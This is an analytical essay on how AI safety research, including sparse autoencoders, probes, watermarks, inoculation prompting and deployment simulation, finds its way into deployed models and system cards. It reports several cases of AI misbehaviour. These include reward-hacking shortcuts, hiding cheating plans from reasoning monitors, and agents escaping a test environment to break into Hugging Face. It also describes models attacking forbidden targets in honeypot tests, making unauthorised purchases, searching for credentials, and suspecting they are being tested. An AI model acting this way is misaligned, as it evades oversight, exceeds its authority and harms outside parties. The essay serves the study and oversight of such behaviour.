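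One remedy they tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable in this particular task. The model kept taking shortcuts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that a model with permission to take the shortcut doesn't learn to associate it with bad behaviour in general.

When the paper came out, Anthropic said it was already using the technique to train Claude, and recommended it as a backstop for hacks that other measures miss. Anthropic had adopted the technique before anyone could cite the paper, so the paper's academic reputation can't have been the reason. The company's statement is the only evidence of use, because customers can't tell from a finished model what instructions it had during training. The statement dates from 2025, and newer models may have been trained differently.

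### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

While a language model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers, *x*, that nobody can read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of simpler patterns:

*x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a pattern that researchers hope stands for one concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. Training reduces the error in rebuilding *x* plus a penalty, *λ* × (*f₁* + *f₂* + … + *fₙ*). A larger *λ* sets more *f* values to zero, so a person has fewer concepts to look at, but the copy of *x* is less accurate.

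In 2024, ICLR, another leading conference, accepted an early paper on applying the method to language models. That May, Anthropic reported finding millions of patterns in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in a user's request. They compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from its training examples. The sparse autoencoders did clearly worse, and in March 2025 the team announced that it would give work on them lower priority.

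Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders in model audits. In September 2025 it reported that when it turned down patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes further trials in the model's alignment assessment, alongside two newer methods for studying a model's internal workings.

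The two companies used the method for different tasks. DeepMind knew what it wanted to detect and could train a probe on labelled examples. An auditor looking for unanticipated problems has no such examples, so a dictionary of unnamed patterns may help even if it is less accurate than a probe.

The linear probe has gone further into deployed AI systems than the competing method. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes for studying neural networks. Ten years later, Anthropic's lower-compute classifiers included them, and Google reported running them on Gemini to detect misuse. OpenAI also starts with probes when it monitors its own models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models and investigating agents then examine whatever the probes flag. A probe adds almost no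 computing to each request, which probably matters more to a product team than how much the method reveals about the model.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem that they could test straight away, using a weak model to train a strong one. They wanted to know how much of the strong model's ability would survive training on the weak model's mistakes, and measured it as

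*share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)*

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, a student trained on the teacher's answers gets 84%, and a student trained on correct answers gets 90%, then the teacher's student has recovered 24 of the 30 points in the gap, or 80%. On language tasks, a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform close to GPT-3.5, if the training also reinforced the student's own confident answers. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

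ICML, also a leading conference, accepted the paper in 2024. OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported using the method on a released model, so the paper remains classified as having no documented use. The lack of use is partly because the paper addresses a future problem. The method also did worst on the task closest to how companies train chatbots. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the paper in May 2024, five months after it came out, which left fewer people to develop the method.

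OpenAI now faces a practical form of the problem of checking a stronger model with a weaker one. It used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that Astra was adjusting its behaviour to its tests. The older model followed written instructions and did not train Astra.

### Two text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its model wrote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually has several good candidates for each. Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, uses a secret key to label every candidate 0 or 1, seemingly at random. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates with its usual probabilities and keeps one labelled 1 if either is. The real system runs several such rounds, like a knockout tournament.

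Ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 ones, give or take 7. If the two candidates differ at a third of the positions, watermarked text of the same length would have about 117, which is moderately suspicious. At 600 tokens, ordinary text has about 300 ones, give or take 12, and would almost never reach the watermarked text's 350 or so by chance. Long watermarked texts are therefore much easier to identify than short ones.

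Google began using the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini chatbot in May 2024, and *Nature* published the paper on it that October. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text almost identically.

OpenAI's watermark came from work by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who temporarily joined the company in 2022. In the scheme he described that year, a secret key gives each candidate for the next token a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it would normally have. Each candidate is still chosen with probability *p* on average, so writing quality shouldn't suffer.

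In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had kept a watermarking tool ready for about a year without releasing it. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. But in a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor's chatbot didn't. OpenAI also gave public reasons for caution, including that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that heavy changes to a text weakened detection. The tool had no documented use at the time of the report.

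The drawbacks each company considered explain their different decisions better than accuracy or academic esteem does. Both reported good results on long texts, and Google acted before it had the *Nature* paper. Google tested whether a watermark made answers worse and found that it didn't, while OpenAI asked whether users would leave if they knew about one, and many said they would. People rating Google's answers may not have known about the watermark, so its test doesn't show whether users would leave. Losing chatbot users would probably also have hurt OpenAI more, because ChatGPT was its main product and Google had many others.

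### Esteem and use compared

| Idea | Standing at publication | Highest documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | NeurIPS, 2017 | Training or product |
| Constitutional AI | Company preprint, 2022 | Training or product |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Company preprint, 2025 | Release decision |
| Inoculation prompting | Company preprint, 2025 | Training or product |
| Sparse autoencoders | ICLR, 2024 | Testing |
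| Weak-to-strong generalization | ICML, 2024 | None |
| SynthID-Text | *Nature*, 2024 | Training or product |
| OpenAI's text watermark | No full paper | None by August 2024 |

All three company preprints reached at least training or the product, while only two of the four papers in selective venues did. Eight well-known cases are far too few to show that peer review holds an idea back, and a team busy putting a safeguard into a product may not submit its work to a conference.

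A more promising pattern is that the papers on Constitutional Classifiers and SynthID-Text measured the safeguard's drawbacks on real traffic, in refused requests, computing or user ratings. The papers on weak-to-strong generalization had no product to measure. If measuring these drawbacks helps a safeguard get adopted, a new safety paper that reports them should be more likely to lead to use than an equally cited one that doesn't. Researchers could test this on papers chosen before anyone knows whether their methods will be used, but they would have to account for the fact that companies may measure drawbacks only once they already plan to use a safeguard.

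### Tracing safeguards back from two system cards

The next table instead starts with measures that OpenAI and Anthropic described around the September 2026 releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the most likely origin of each.

| Likely origin | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Training on written rules; safe completions; training against automated attackers; monitoring of the model's reasoning | Training on a constitution; classifiers for biology and cybersecurity |
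| Security engineering or incidents | Isolation, encryption and access controls; honeypot test; tests of messages between agents | Sandboxing and protection of model files; test scenarios modelled on real incidents |
| Research and company practice together | Deployment Simulation | Automated behavioural audit |
| No clear origin | Asking for approval before purchases; stricter rules for users under 18; automatic review of risky commands | Resistance to instructions hidden in documents |

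The research behind these measures came mostly from the companies. A 2025 OpenAI paper released with GPT-5 described safe completions, a way of training a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. Using one language model to attack another goes back at least to a 2022 DeepMind paper. OpenAI's version is GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose attempts are used to train the model it attacks.

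In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, only a threefold improvement. The two tests differ in many ways, but a model trained against GPT-Red would probably resist GPT-Red's attacks better than others.

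A paper can also affect what a company avoids doing. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat in its written reasoning taught it to hide the plan and cheat anyway. They advised companies not to train against that reasoning. OpenAI now says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant pressure of this kind. Even so, it found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour, and it doesn't yet know why. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A safeguard can therefore lose value even when it is based on a good paper and used on a vast amount of traffic.

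Many of the newest measures came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened isolation and access controls, added encryption, and extended monitoring to cover Astra whenever it operates software tools.

OpenAI also built a honeypot test. Researchers gave a model extremely hard hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and planted an easier target outside the assignment. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. ExploitGym came from academic research, but OpenAI needed the accident to learn what to test with it.

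Another test of the same model makes the zero less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these figures may not predict what it would do on real systems, but they suggest that a test modelled on one accident can miss fairly similar behaviour elsewhere.

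Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the company knew how to prevent the attack but hadn't applied that knowledge to its own experiments, which fits the view that organisation determines the outcome. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face.

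Anthropic's measures have a similar mix of origins. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxes, blocking classifiers and protection of the model's files among the safeguards on its internal use of Claude. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new test scenarios modelled on real incidents and highlights an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic published a similar tool, Petri, in October 2025, but had already described automated audits in a system card that May, so the publication probably made an existing practice public.

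Some measures have no clear origin, often because the idea is too obvious for a research paper. Asking a customer before spending money, for example, is a practice older than AI. It worked well in OpenAI's tests of simulated office tasks, where Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without written instructions on when to ask, and 7.4% with them. For Astra the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. A page of instructions achieved most of the improvement that a new generation of training did, though only for this kind of mistake.

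### When tests change a release

Most of these tests appear in system cards as reassurance, and there is no evidence that a bad result would have stopped a release. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) discusses the decision to hold the model back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Testing for this behaviour therefore figured in a release decision, although the public record doesn't connect that decision to any particular paper.

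Tests can also lead to smaller changes. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI writes that it adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse after finding that the models had become easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

When a company doesn't announce in advance what test result would change its mind, it is harder to tell whether the test mattered. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, agrees that the model hadn't crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed it. A published threshold would at least let outsiders see that a test could stop a release.

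### Research that began with production data

Deployment Simulation reverses the usual path from paper to product, because the researchers needed the product's records to do the research. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Ordinary safety tests are bad at this because their prompts are deliberately made unusually difficult, and models can often tell that they are being tested.

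The method starts with a random sample of real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut off each conversation after a user message and let the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies. If 20 out of 100,000 contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, the researchers forecast that rate for the new model. After the release, they grade real replies in the same way and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

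Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half and OpenAI also had an ordinary test for it. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the ordinary tests did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

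The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to testing whether the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, and across all 20 kinds it was not (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. Where a rate changed by half or more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

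Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses web search as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet in a retrospective test, the same method would have uncovered this behavior in GPT-5.1 before its release. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as simulated search tools that behaved differently from real ones. Such flaws explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

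OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra within three months of publishing the paper in June 2026, so citations can hardly have influenced the decision. It had both Astra and Sol continue 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra's replies received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol's received 73. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

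The comparison has weaknesses. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but such suspicion may not appear in a model's written reasoning. Astra also had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Deployment Simulation has been used for testing at the scale of actual use, but OpenAI hasn't shown that the results changed Astra's release.

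Other companies and universities don't have ChatGPT's records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on about 100,000 of these were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, which is accurate enough to be useful when the rates range from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. For misbehaviour connected with long tasks and software tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This kind of misbehaviour was behind the Hugging Face attack, and only the AI companies have enough data to forecast it well, so a university group with a better idea for forecasting it might be unable to test that idea.

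### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence of use comes from the companies that made the safeguards, and they can revise it. OpenAI changed the Astra system card several times in the month after publication, once to correct health scores distorted by a faulty test setup and once to explain more fully what the alignment tests couldn't establish. Anyone tracing a safeguard through these documents needs to record which version they read.

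Ideas that companies use are much easier to find than ideas they tried and dropped. DeepMind's researchers published their disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, but the public learned from a newspaper how far OpenAI had got with its watermark. Companies may have dropped several other ideas for each one reported, so the share of all ideas that reach a product is probably lower than the share among the eight compared here.

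Even an accurate system card may describe a different system from the one customers are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at ICML in 2026, examined the public documents of 13 companies that develop or host AI models. None of the companies gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety test with the version currently running. Companies change instructions, filters and models after release, so a classifier described in a September system card could be stricter, looser or gone by December. Customers usually can't see which change caused a difference in behaviour.

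Outside assessors with access to a company's own systems could check this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and another outside group examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo's three-day test of Astra shows why access to a model alone isn't enough. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. An assessor inside the company could instead compare the safeguards listed in a system card with those running on a given day, and ask the engineers where each came from.
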